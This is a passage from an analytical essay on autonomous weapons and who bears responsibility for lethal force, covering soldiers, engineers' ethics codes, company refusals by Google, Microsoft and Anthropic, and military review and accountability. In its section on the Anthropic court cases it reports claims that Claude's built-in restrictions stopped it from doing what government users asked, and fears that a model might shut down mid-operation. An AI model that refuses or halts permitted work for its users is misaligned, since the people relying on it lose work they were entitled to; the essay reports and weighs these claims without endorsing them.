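Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, still wants people to decide when to use force, even though his own judgment once failed. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

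Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, where there is little clutter. In a street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from context, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

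His own story complicates this claim, because experienced soldiers inferred intent from context and got it wrong after a day of fighting that would have impaired anyone. Heller could use the same incident to argue for the machine. Admitting responsibility would not have helped the wounded men either.

The story does support the value of having someone who knows that the decision was his. Ramos could say what he had seen and heard, which of his sources had misled him and why he had believed them, and he was still thinking about it 17 years later. Other officers can learn from that account. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can also accept responsibility, and the law may hold him to it. But unless the system had kept a record that people could follow, he could say only that he trusted it.

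### Whose choice remains

The third premise therefore holds for an autonomous weapon that nobody can call back, at least for the choice of a particular target. It holds to a lesser degree for supervised weapons and for software that proposes targets, depending on how much time and information the human operator has and whether a refusal would stop the attack. Commanders still choose the area, the hours and the kind of target, and officers still decide how many civilian deaths to accept.

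Most of Melinki's platoon commanders ignored his order to shoot and let the farm workers pass, but the police in Kafr Qasim obeyed. If he had instead sent armed drones to every village, set to fire at anyone outdoors after 5 p.m., the outcome would have depended on his choice alone. A more humane commander could have spared every village, including Kafr Qasim, with one setting. Under Melinki's order, the drones would have done in every village what the police did in Kafr Qasim.

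The workers in the neighboring villages lived because the men who stopped them could see who they were. The drone operators might have felt the same pity if they had been watching, but the workers could not have reached them.

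## Engineers and companies as a substitute

An autonomous weapon's behavior depends on choices that engineers made months before the attack, at a company that chose to sell it. Arkin's plan to build the law into the machine relies on those people, and so does the hope that companies will keep their products out of unlawful attacks. Engineering is also a profession, with written codes and a tradition of refusing unsafe work. If its norms restrained engineers as well as military norms restrain good soldiers, the fourth premise, that nothing of equal strength replaces military norms, would be false.

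### Two professions compared

| | Soldiers | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and licensing | Armed forces select, train and swear in every member | Almost anyone may write software, usually without a license |
| Duty to refuse | The law requires them to refuse a manifestly unlawful order | No comparable legal duty, only professional codes |
| Sanctions | Court martial, prison, loss of rank | Expulsion from a society they did not have to join |
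| Presence at the act | On the spot, or watching by video | Absent, often by months |
| Knowledge of the victim | May see a face, a surrender or a child | Know a class of target, such as "propane tank" |
| Peers | Comrades see the conduct and judge it | Colleagues see the code but rarely the attack |

Licensing could be stricter. American states license the engineers who sign off on bridges, and can revoke those licenses. But most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, including most people who design weapons. The national council of engineering examiners introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only about 80 people had taken it.

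Courts have convicted suppliers in extreme cases. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz and he knew that the SS was killing people with it. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, received the same sentence. The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after its legal adviser said there was no evidence that he could have influenced or stopped the sales. By that standard most engineers on a weapons project would be acquitted, since few of them know whom an army will attack and fewer could prevent it. A rifleman who shoots a prisoner on orders cannot use that defense, because he knows whom he is shooting and could refuse to fire.

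In other respects engineers are better placed than soldiers. Unlike Heller's exhausted recruit, they are rested and safe, and they can consult a lawyer before deciding how a drone should treat a person with raised hands. But the Ukrainian pilots who spared Ruslan Anitin were responding to one man pleading in a trench, while an engineer has to anticipate such a person and find a way for a camera to recognize him. If nobody on the team thinks of surrender, the weapon will not be designed to respond to it.

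### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), the largest society of computing professionals, tells members in its code of ethics to avoid harm, including "unjustified physical or mental injury". The word "unjustified" means that the code does not rule out weapons. When a system is meant to cause harm, the people responsible must make sure that the harm is "ethically justified", but they do not have to convince anyone outside the project.

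The code also requires members to report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to "blow the whistle", though ACM warns that misguided reports can also do harm. Members of the IEEE, the main society of electrical and electronics engineers, promise to hold paramount "the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint text of ACM and the IEEE's computer society, puts the public interest first among its eight principles.

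For an engineer who builds weapons, "the public" could mean the citizens whom the weapon defends or the villagers who live near its targets. IHL protects civilians on both sides, and soldiers learn its protections as rules about particular people, such as the prisoner in front of them. The engineering codes have no rule as specific as the one against killing prisoners.

Codes like ACM's also reach few people. According to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, ACM expected all its nearly 100,000 members to follow its code, but most of the world's programmers do not belong to ACM. Members who break the code can lose their membership but still keep their jobs.

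### An experiment on the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code changes developers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years of experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showing them a short version of it.

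Participants then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Another resembled the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code home and later joined a competitor.

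Seeing ACM's code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 questions, for students or professionals. On the emissions question, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to build the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it. Among students, 5 of the 29 who saw the code and 7 of the 34 who did not were willing. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code.

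The null result has limits. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a change of ten percentage points on any one question. The control group also heard that the company valued ethics, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Reading a page once is also weak training, like the PowerPoint briefings that American soldiers in Iraq complained about. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other occupations found fewer unethical choices when a code was present.

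Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal did seem to matter. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterward had agreed to build the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, so those who followed such news may have cared more to begin with. Still, the result fits the military studies' finding that discussing real cases works better than reciting rules. In a news release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill supported keeping the code up to date but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behavior.

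Later work suggests that many engineers already see the problem but lack the power to act on it. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners' ethical concerns included military uses of their work. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their jobs or because their employer's incentives worked against it. If this is typical, better ethics codes and courses will accomplish little unless engineers can also refuse work without losing their livelihoods.

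### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and it also fits targeting systems well. One team collects images, and contractors in another country label them. A second team trains the software, a third sets the confidence threshold for an attack, and another firm installs the software on a drone. An officer then chooses the area where the drone will operate. Even if they all do their own tasks competently, the drone may still strike a gas station full of people.

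Each person can truthfully describe the contribution as small. Soldiers in a firing squad can too, but they see the body. McNamara and colleagues cite Susan Harrington's study of employees who misused computer systems, which found that codes of conduct had little effect on them and that a tendency to deny responsibility had more. Responsibility is easy to deny in an industry that divides its work into small parts.

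At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections with their managers about software that cheated emissions tests, but did not go to the authorities. Researchers have estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. Nobody had to choose who would die, and the company found enough engineers willing to write the software.

The same scandal also shows the opposite of the problem of many hands, because a few people's decision went into about 11 million cars. A soldier who refuses to shoot spares the people in front of him. Suppose an engineer persuades a team to make a weapon wait for a clearer image, which prevents a wrongful attack in 1 percent of engagements. Over 10,000 engagements, the change prevents 100 wrongful attacks, more than any soldier's refusal is likely to prevent. An engineer who lets the weapon fire on a less clear image to win a contract does damage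 on a similar scale.

So although responsibility is spread across many people, power is concentrated in the few who choose the classes of target, set the thresholds and decide what the operator can change. An army that wanted engineers to carry some of the soldiers' responsibility could require a named engineer to sign for each of those choices, as the engineer of a bridge does. The engineer would at least know, as Ramos did in Khost, that the decision was theirs. But the army could still change the settings after delivery, and the engineer might never find out.

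### Error as an engineering tolerance

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think that engineering offers a better model for autonomous weapons than soldiering does. In "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), they respond to a 2007 argument by Sparrow about who would be responsible if such a weapon killed civilians unlawfully. It seems unfair to blame the programmers for behavior they could not predict, or the officer for a target the officer did not choose, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

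Simpson and Müller reply that societies deal with this situation all the time. No bridge is safe in every possible storm, so a public authority decides how severe a storm the bridge must withstand, weighing the cost, and engineers build to that standard. If a worse storm destroys the bridge and kills people, perhaps nobody is to blame, but if the bridge fails because the builder used cheap steel, the builder is. They propose that governments set a tolerance for autonomous weapons in the same way, as a maximum rate of wrongful killing. The government would then be responsible for the standard, the engineers for meeting it, and the commander for using the weapon only in the conditions it was built for.

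The remaining moral question for them is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. It takes danger away from soldiers, but it must not do so by putting civilians in more danger than a war fought by soldiers would. They think some weapons will pass this test, and that governments have a duty to regulate design and manufacture so that weapons that fail it do not reach the battlefield.

The law of war already contains a tolerance of this kind. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires that no more than one in a thousand anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery still work after 120 days. This restraint depends on the fuse, which an engineer can test, rather than on the conscience of the soldier who fires the mines.

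Testing is harder for a weapon that selects targets. To be 95 percent confident that it makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements, an army would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a single wrongful attack. Objects on the test range, such as propane tanks, would have to resemble those in a city. If the enemy changes its uniforms or vehicles, some of the trials no longer count.

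The people who set a tolerance also have to keep to it when it becomes inconvenient. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it did not have enough weapons that met the standard. The civilians who bear the risk of a weapon usually live in another country, so unlike drivers who cross an unsafe bridge, they cannot vote against the officials who approved it.

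Simpson and Müller's proposal is most useful for errors. It would have given investigators a standard for judging a faulty detector. It does not cover a weapon that works as its makers intended, and the Zaporizhzhia drone appears to have been seeking a target its makers intended. Because a tolerance only limits how often a machine may fail at its purpose, somebody still has to object to the purpose itself.

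### Google's engineers and Project Maven

Engineers have sometimes objected to a weapon's purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, left in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not building an atomic bomb, but his colleagues finished the American one.

Google's employees were more successful, for a time. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use software to identify people and vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms.

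The employees were many, hard to replace and in agreement, and they could speak publicly without breaking the law. A soldier who wants to object to a program has none of these advantages. The employees changed their employer's conduct, but other companies continued the project. The software company Palantir became a main contractor, and American staffs later used its Maven Smart System in the war with Iran.

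The restraint did not last at Google either. In February 2025 the company removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. It now promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which does not rule out weapons work. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Protest had also become riskier, as Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

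Military norms also decay, as they did among Australian special forces in Afghanistan. But an army that drops its rule against killing prisoners breaks the law, whereas Google could legally remove its pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its website.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes. In 2003 a lieutenant in the same unit had stopped a bombing by withholding a report.

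Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired outside lawyers to investigate. On September 25, 2025, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Some employees had campaigned for months against the company's work for the military, and Microsoft had fired several of them over protests.

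The case shows that a company can enforce its terms against an army at war. But Microsoft does not read its customers' data, so it learned what the unit was doing from journalists, who had learned it from people inside Israeli intelligence. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings out within days of the first report, and sources expected it to use Amazon's cloud instead. The people whose calls it recorded probably gained little, unless the publicity made the unit more careful.

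### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, over the company's refusal to allow two uses of its model, is the fullest test so far of whether a company can keep a limit that its own government opposes. The undisputed facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The version for national security users had looser terms than the commercial one. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those terms in place.

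That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare and argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

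On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He would do the latter under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

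Amodei refused the day before the deadline. About an hour after Trump's order to federal agencies on February 27, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon issued the formal label on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon and written the memo justifying the label, emailed him about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

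Like Microsoft, Anthropic had no direct way of knowing how its customer used the product, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Its limits on that use were purely contractual, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. If officers had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it, and could have enforced the contract only after the fact, whereas a soldier can refuse at the moment of the attack.

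### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under each law to a different court. Both courts have now ruled.

| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A defense procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
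| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish the company's public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did the company get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck down the label and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The judges upheld the label, 2 to 1 |

The two laws differ, but the judges also read the same events differently. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might use a hidden "backdoor" to disable Claude during a battle. Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access, and found that the government had largely retreated from the claim. The government's remaining argument was "trust", which in her view meant that officials resented the criticism.

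The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found a risk in the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles, and those built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One such episode occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Lin noted that Anthropic worked to fix the problem when it learned of it.

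The courts also disagreed about an incident during a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive, whom the Pentagon has not named, had apparently questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. The majority reasoned that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection, and that nobody had identified any step the company took to stop the use.

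The label has had practical effects, whatever the courts decide. A few days after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The label Lin had not reviewed was still in force. In its lawsuit, the company put its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

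On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

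### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon has a serious argument that in a democracy, voters choose the people who decide how the country uses force and can remove them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. This argument does not depend on Hegseth's insults or on the idea that Anthropic is a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

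Soldiers also have to know that their equipment will work. The majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. The company may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack would see it differently. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

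Private conscience can also support any position. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that building a company's morality into a model could endanger soldiers and civilians (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite coverage so that Ukrainian naval drones could attack the Russian fleet in Crimea. People who applaud Anthropic's refusal may think less of Musk's, but in both cases company owners or executives limited what an elected government could do in war.

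Anthropic's position also goes further than a soldier's duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. The company refused lawful uses, and an officer who refused a lawful order would face a court martial.

The company has good answers to some of this. It never claimed the right to approve operations, and Amodei wrote that the military, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Unlike a soldier, a supplier has sworn no oath, and it may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, as a manufacturer might refuse to certify a truck for loads it cannot carry. Lin emphasized that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. An article on the legal site Just Security distinguishes that operational choice, to which courts should defer, from the legal sanction of a designation that pressures other companies not to deal with the supplier. Democratic control of the military justifies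 buying from another vendor, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company.

The "all lawful uses" clause also lets the government decide what is lawful, as it did with the attacks on suspected drug boats. In practice, a company that accepts the clause accepts the judgment of the government's own lawyers, at least until a court rules, and courts rarely rule on wars. This is a reason to want some check outside the chain of command, but it does not show that a software company should be that check.

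### When rivals will supply

Companies can keep the software from a government only if every capable company refuses to sell it. If five companies could do the job and each independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing, the government would still have about a 41 percent chance of finding a seller. If each had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the government's chance would be about 97 percent. Refusal by soldiers partly avoids this weakness, because a large crime needs many soldiers and a few who refuse can disrupt or expose it.

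In practice, a company's decision depends partly on its rivals. Refusing a contract looks pointless as well as expensive when a rival may take it, and since February 2026 companies have also known that refusing may bring a government-wide ban. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their support suggests that some engineers share a norm across companies, as soldiers in different regiments do, but it did not stop their employers from supplying the Pentagon.

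Refusal still delays the buyer. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days from March 5 to remove Anthropic's products. Ten days after the deadline, it was still moving its classified work off them and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A company has more leverage when its product is well ahead of its rivals'. While the dispute was in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

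The closest suppliers have come to a successful boycott was over executions in the United States. From 2011, drug companies, many of them European, stopped selling lethal injection drugs to prisons, and the European Union restricted exports. In 2016 Pfizer closed the last open-market source of approved drugs. States had to postpone executions, and some stopped carrying them out. Others bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret, or changed the method. In 2024 Alabama put a man to death with nitrogen gas. The boycott worked as well as it did because there were few manufacturers, executions were a tiny part of their business, and European governments backed them.

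Few of these conditions hold for military AI. Several American companies can supply it, the contracts are large, and the government itself is pressing them to sell. Armies can also download models whose developers have published the weights, or build simple systems from commercial parts, as Russia appears to have done with the Zaporizhzhia drone, without Nvidia's approval. As far as anyone knows, no company refused to build that drone's software, and there may have been no company in a position to refuse.

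When companies' refusals have had an effect, they have mostly delayed a military use, made it more expensive or made it public. Publicity may be the most valuable of these effects. Voters and legislators learned from Anthropic's refusal that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limit on autonomous weapons beyond the law and its own policy, and Google's employees told the public about Maven when few people had heard of it. But a limit in one company's contract ends with the contract, while a limit set by the Pentagon or Congress would bind whichever company sold the software.

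## Military institutions as a substitute

A government can attach limits to every weapon it buys from any company, and those limits can work even if the people using the weapons do not believe in them. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 552 civilians killed in air attacks by foreign and Afghan government forces in 2008. It counted 359 in 2009, the year McChrystal restricted strikes on houses, and 171 in 2010, although the number of foreign troops had roughly doubled since 2008. In Iraq, commanders began investigating every checkpoint shooting in 2006, and civilian deaths in these shootings reportedly fell from about one a day to about one a week. Other things changed in both wars, but the militaries had changed the orders given to pilots and sentries rather than choosing kinder people for those jobs.

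If orders can restrain tired and frightened people, they might restrain machines more reliably, because machines follow their settings exactly. An army could then keep its restraint after losing its restrained soldiers, as long as its checks work and its leaders want them to. This is the most serious challenge to the fourth premise.

### One weapon, from design to attack

An officer could choose an area for a small drone designed to destroy armored vehicles. The drone would fly there, search with its camera, pick a vehicle and dive into it. In the United States, it would have to meet the requirements of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy.

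Lawyers review a new weapon early. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires one to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the Protocol but has reviewed its new weapons since 1974. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. The drone would probably pass, because in some places, such as an open desert, only tanks would be in view of its camera.

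Traditionally, the review leaves the lawfulness of each attack to the soldier who makes it. For this drone, the lawyers also have to examine how the software picks targets, because nobody will check its choices later. If engineers then retrain the software on new images, the drone is no longer the weapon the lawyers approved. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its findings or consult anyone outside its own government, and only a minority of the Protocol's more than 170 parties are known to review weapons regularly. Russia is a party, so it had a duty to review the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

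The directive adds a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the drone before development and again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that it will stay within the time and area its commander sets and that the test plans are realistic. Weapons that only attack targets a person has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

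| Step | Who can say no | What they know | How the refusal can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Military lawyers | The design and its intended use | Engineers change the software later |
| Senior review, twice | Three Pentagon officials | Legal findings, test plans and results | The deputy secretary waives it |
| Testing | Testers, who can only advise | How the drone behaves on a range | Officials field it anyway |
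| Planning the attack | The commander, with a legal adviser | The area, the hour, the class of target | The commander may reject the advice |
| Flight | The operator, if there is a radio link | What the camera shows | The link drops, or there are two seconds left |
| Investigation | Inspectors, prosecutors, courts | Wreckage, logs, witnesses | The victims are already dead |

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that other fields where mistakes do serious harm arrived at much the same arrangement, "a person with something to lose, placed at a defined point", such as the pharmacist between doctor and patient. Several such people are involved in getting a drone to its target, and between them they could stop a badly designed weapon or a careless plan. But everyone who acts before the flight decides about a class of attacks, and only the operator could see a school bus behind the armored carrier.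 An army that expects the enemy to jam its radios will want a drone that does not need an operator.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes giving the earlier decisions more weight through "advance control directives", in which commanders set out beforehand what a system may do. These are modelled on the instructions patients write for their own medical care. They would force commanders to think in advance and would leave a document to hold them to. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who guesses wrong about the future suffers the consequences, while a commander's directive applies to strangers.

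A human at a late step may also have little left to decide. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that once software combines and interprets intelligence, a person in that part of the process is "ineffectual in almost any sense". The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza fit that description.

### Punishing the commander

Fear of punishment restrains commanders as well as soldiers. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in Manila. This doctrine, now called command responsibility, appears in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and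 failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Command responsibility fits machines badly because a machine cannot intend anything, so it cannot commit the crime for which its commander would answer. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a further problem: the commander authorizes the attack before the machine carries it out, and so can deny knowing what it would do. The paper rejects the argument that anyone who knows a system's capabilities "should have known" its results, because a fast system may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

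The gap is narrower than it first appears. A commander who sends the drone into a busy street, knowing that it confuses buses with armored carriers, has personally launched an indiscriminate attack, and prosecutors can charge that without relying on command responsibility. The doctrine's weakness also matters most the first time the drone fails. Once it has destroyed a bus, its commander has been warned, and launching it again without finding out what went wrong would be much harder to excuse.

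States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carries it out. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed extending this responsibility through "war torts", under which a state would owe compensation for unlawful harm caused by its weapons even if no individual was guilty. Compensation would help victims' families and give governments a reason to buy better weapons, but it would not stop a government that was willing to pay.

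### Records

The Australian patrols hid murders by planting pistols beside the bodies and agreeing on a story, neither of which a drone does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that logs each of the software's verdicts with the name of the officer who approved the plan. With such records, the Brereton inquiry might not have needed four years and 423 interviews.

However, a record helps only if somebody reads it and is free to act on it. A soldier's helmet camera filmed the shooting of Dad Mohammad in 2012, but the Australian public did not see the footage until 2020. American forces filmed their second strike on the two men clinging to a wrecked boat in September 2025, and Hegseth refused to release the full video. Machine records therefore work well against a patrol that deceives its officers but poorly against senior officials who control the archive. The army may not even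 receive a record from a one-way drone, because the drone destroys itself.

Identifying who carried out an attack also does not ensure that they face consequences. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) examined eleven cyber operations and found that the technical evidence of who was behind them was comparatively strong, but legal consequences and compensation were close to absent. This finding relies on the paper's own scoring, and cyberattacks are easier to deny than missile strikes, but the pattern is similar to the one in Afghanistan.

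One answer is to send copies of the records automatically to people outside the chain of command. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that democracies already have bodies that receive secret operational material, such as the legislative committees that oversee intelligence agencies. Civilian regulators offer another model. Cummings (2026) explains in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* that American car companies must report crashes of their self-driving vehicles to the national highway safety agency. No comparable public reporting exists for autonomous weapons.

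### Procedures without a culture

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. The driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, was loading containers of water, which analysts mistook for explosives. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists examined video and spoke to the family. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

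The strike followed hours of surveillance with many people watching, which is more checking than most attacks get. But it seems that no one had the job of arguing that the driver was innocent.

The same thing can happen gradually. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the booster rockets for years. Since every shuttle came back, managers read each flight as more evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On the night before the disaster, engineers used the established procedure to object to launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. The paper's cases were chosen because they ended in failure, so they cannot show how often such drift ends badly. But an army whose drones had flown a thousand missions without a known mistake would face the same temptation to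 treat its record as evidence of safety, and the temptation would be stronger if nobody was on the ground to count the dead.

People also sometimes fail to stop a system when they can. *The Law of Stop* (2026) classified 1,213 incidents involving civilian AI systems. In 972 of them nothing stopped the system, and in 340 of those someone had a way to stop it but did not use it.

Chateigner (2026) analyzed eight incidents and found that no single safeguard was enough. The cases described here fit that finding. The hospital in Kunduz was struck despite a list of protected sites, and the convoy in Uruzgan was struck despite hours of video. This is a reason to have several safeguards, but they help less if they share a weakness. Suppose four checks each catch half of all mistaken targets. If they fail independently, only about 6 percent of the mistakes get through. If a quarter of the mistakes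 instead come from an outdated database that all four checks rely on, so that none of them can catch those mistakes, about 30 percent get through. The strike on the girls' school in Minab appears to have been a mistake of this sort.

Military rules can't easily make soldiers willing to become unpopular by objecting. Soldiers learn whether objecting is worthwhile from what happens to those who do. In 2012 Lieutenant Clint Lorance ordered his platoon in Afghanistan to fire on three men with a motorcycle, and two died. Members of the platoon testified against him, and a court-martial sentenced him to 19 years for murder. President Trump pardoned him in 2019, after a campaign on his behalf in which Hegseth, then a television host, was prominent. The military's procedures had worked, but a soldier deciding today whether to report a lieutenant knows that the case ended in a pardon.

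### The American test

The Pentagon responded to the Kabul strike, and to press investigations of earlier air strikes, with a plan that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved in August 2022. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the commands that plan operations. Their job was to improve what planners knew about the civilians around a target, challenge the assumptions behind a strike and make investigations consistent. The program relied on staff assigned to question strikes, whom the Kabul strike had lacked, rather than on the conscience of whoever fired.

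In 2025 the new leadership dismantled much of this. In January Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with those of many other departments. In February Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks". In March news organizations reported that the Pentagon was closing its civilian-harm policy office and planned to shut the center, although Congress had written it into law. In September the Pentagon agreed to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. The Army also made law-of-war training optional for operational units.

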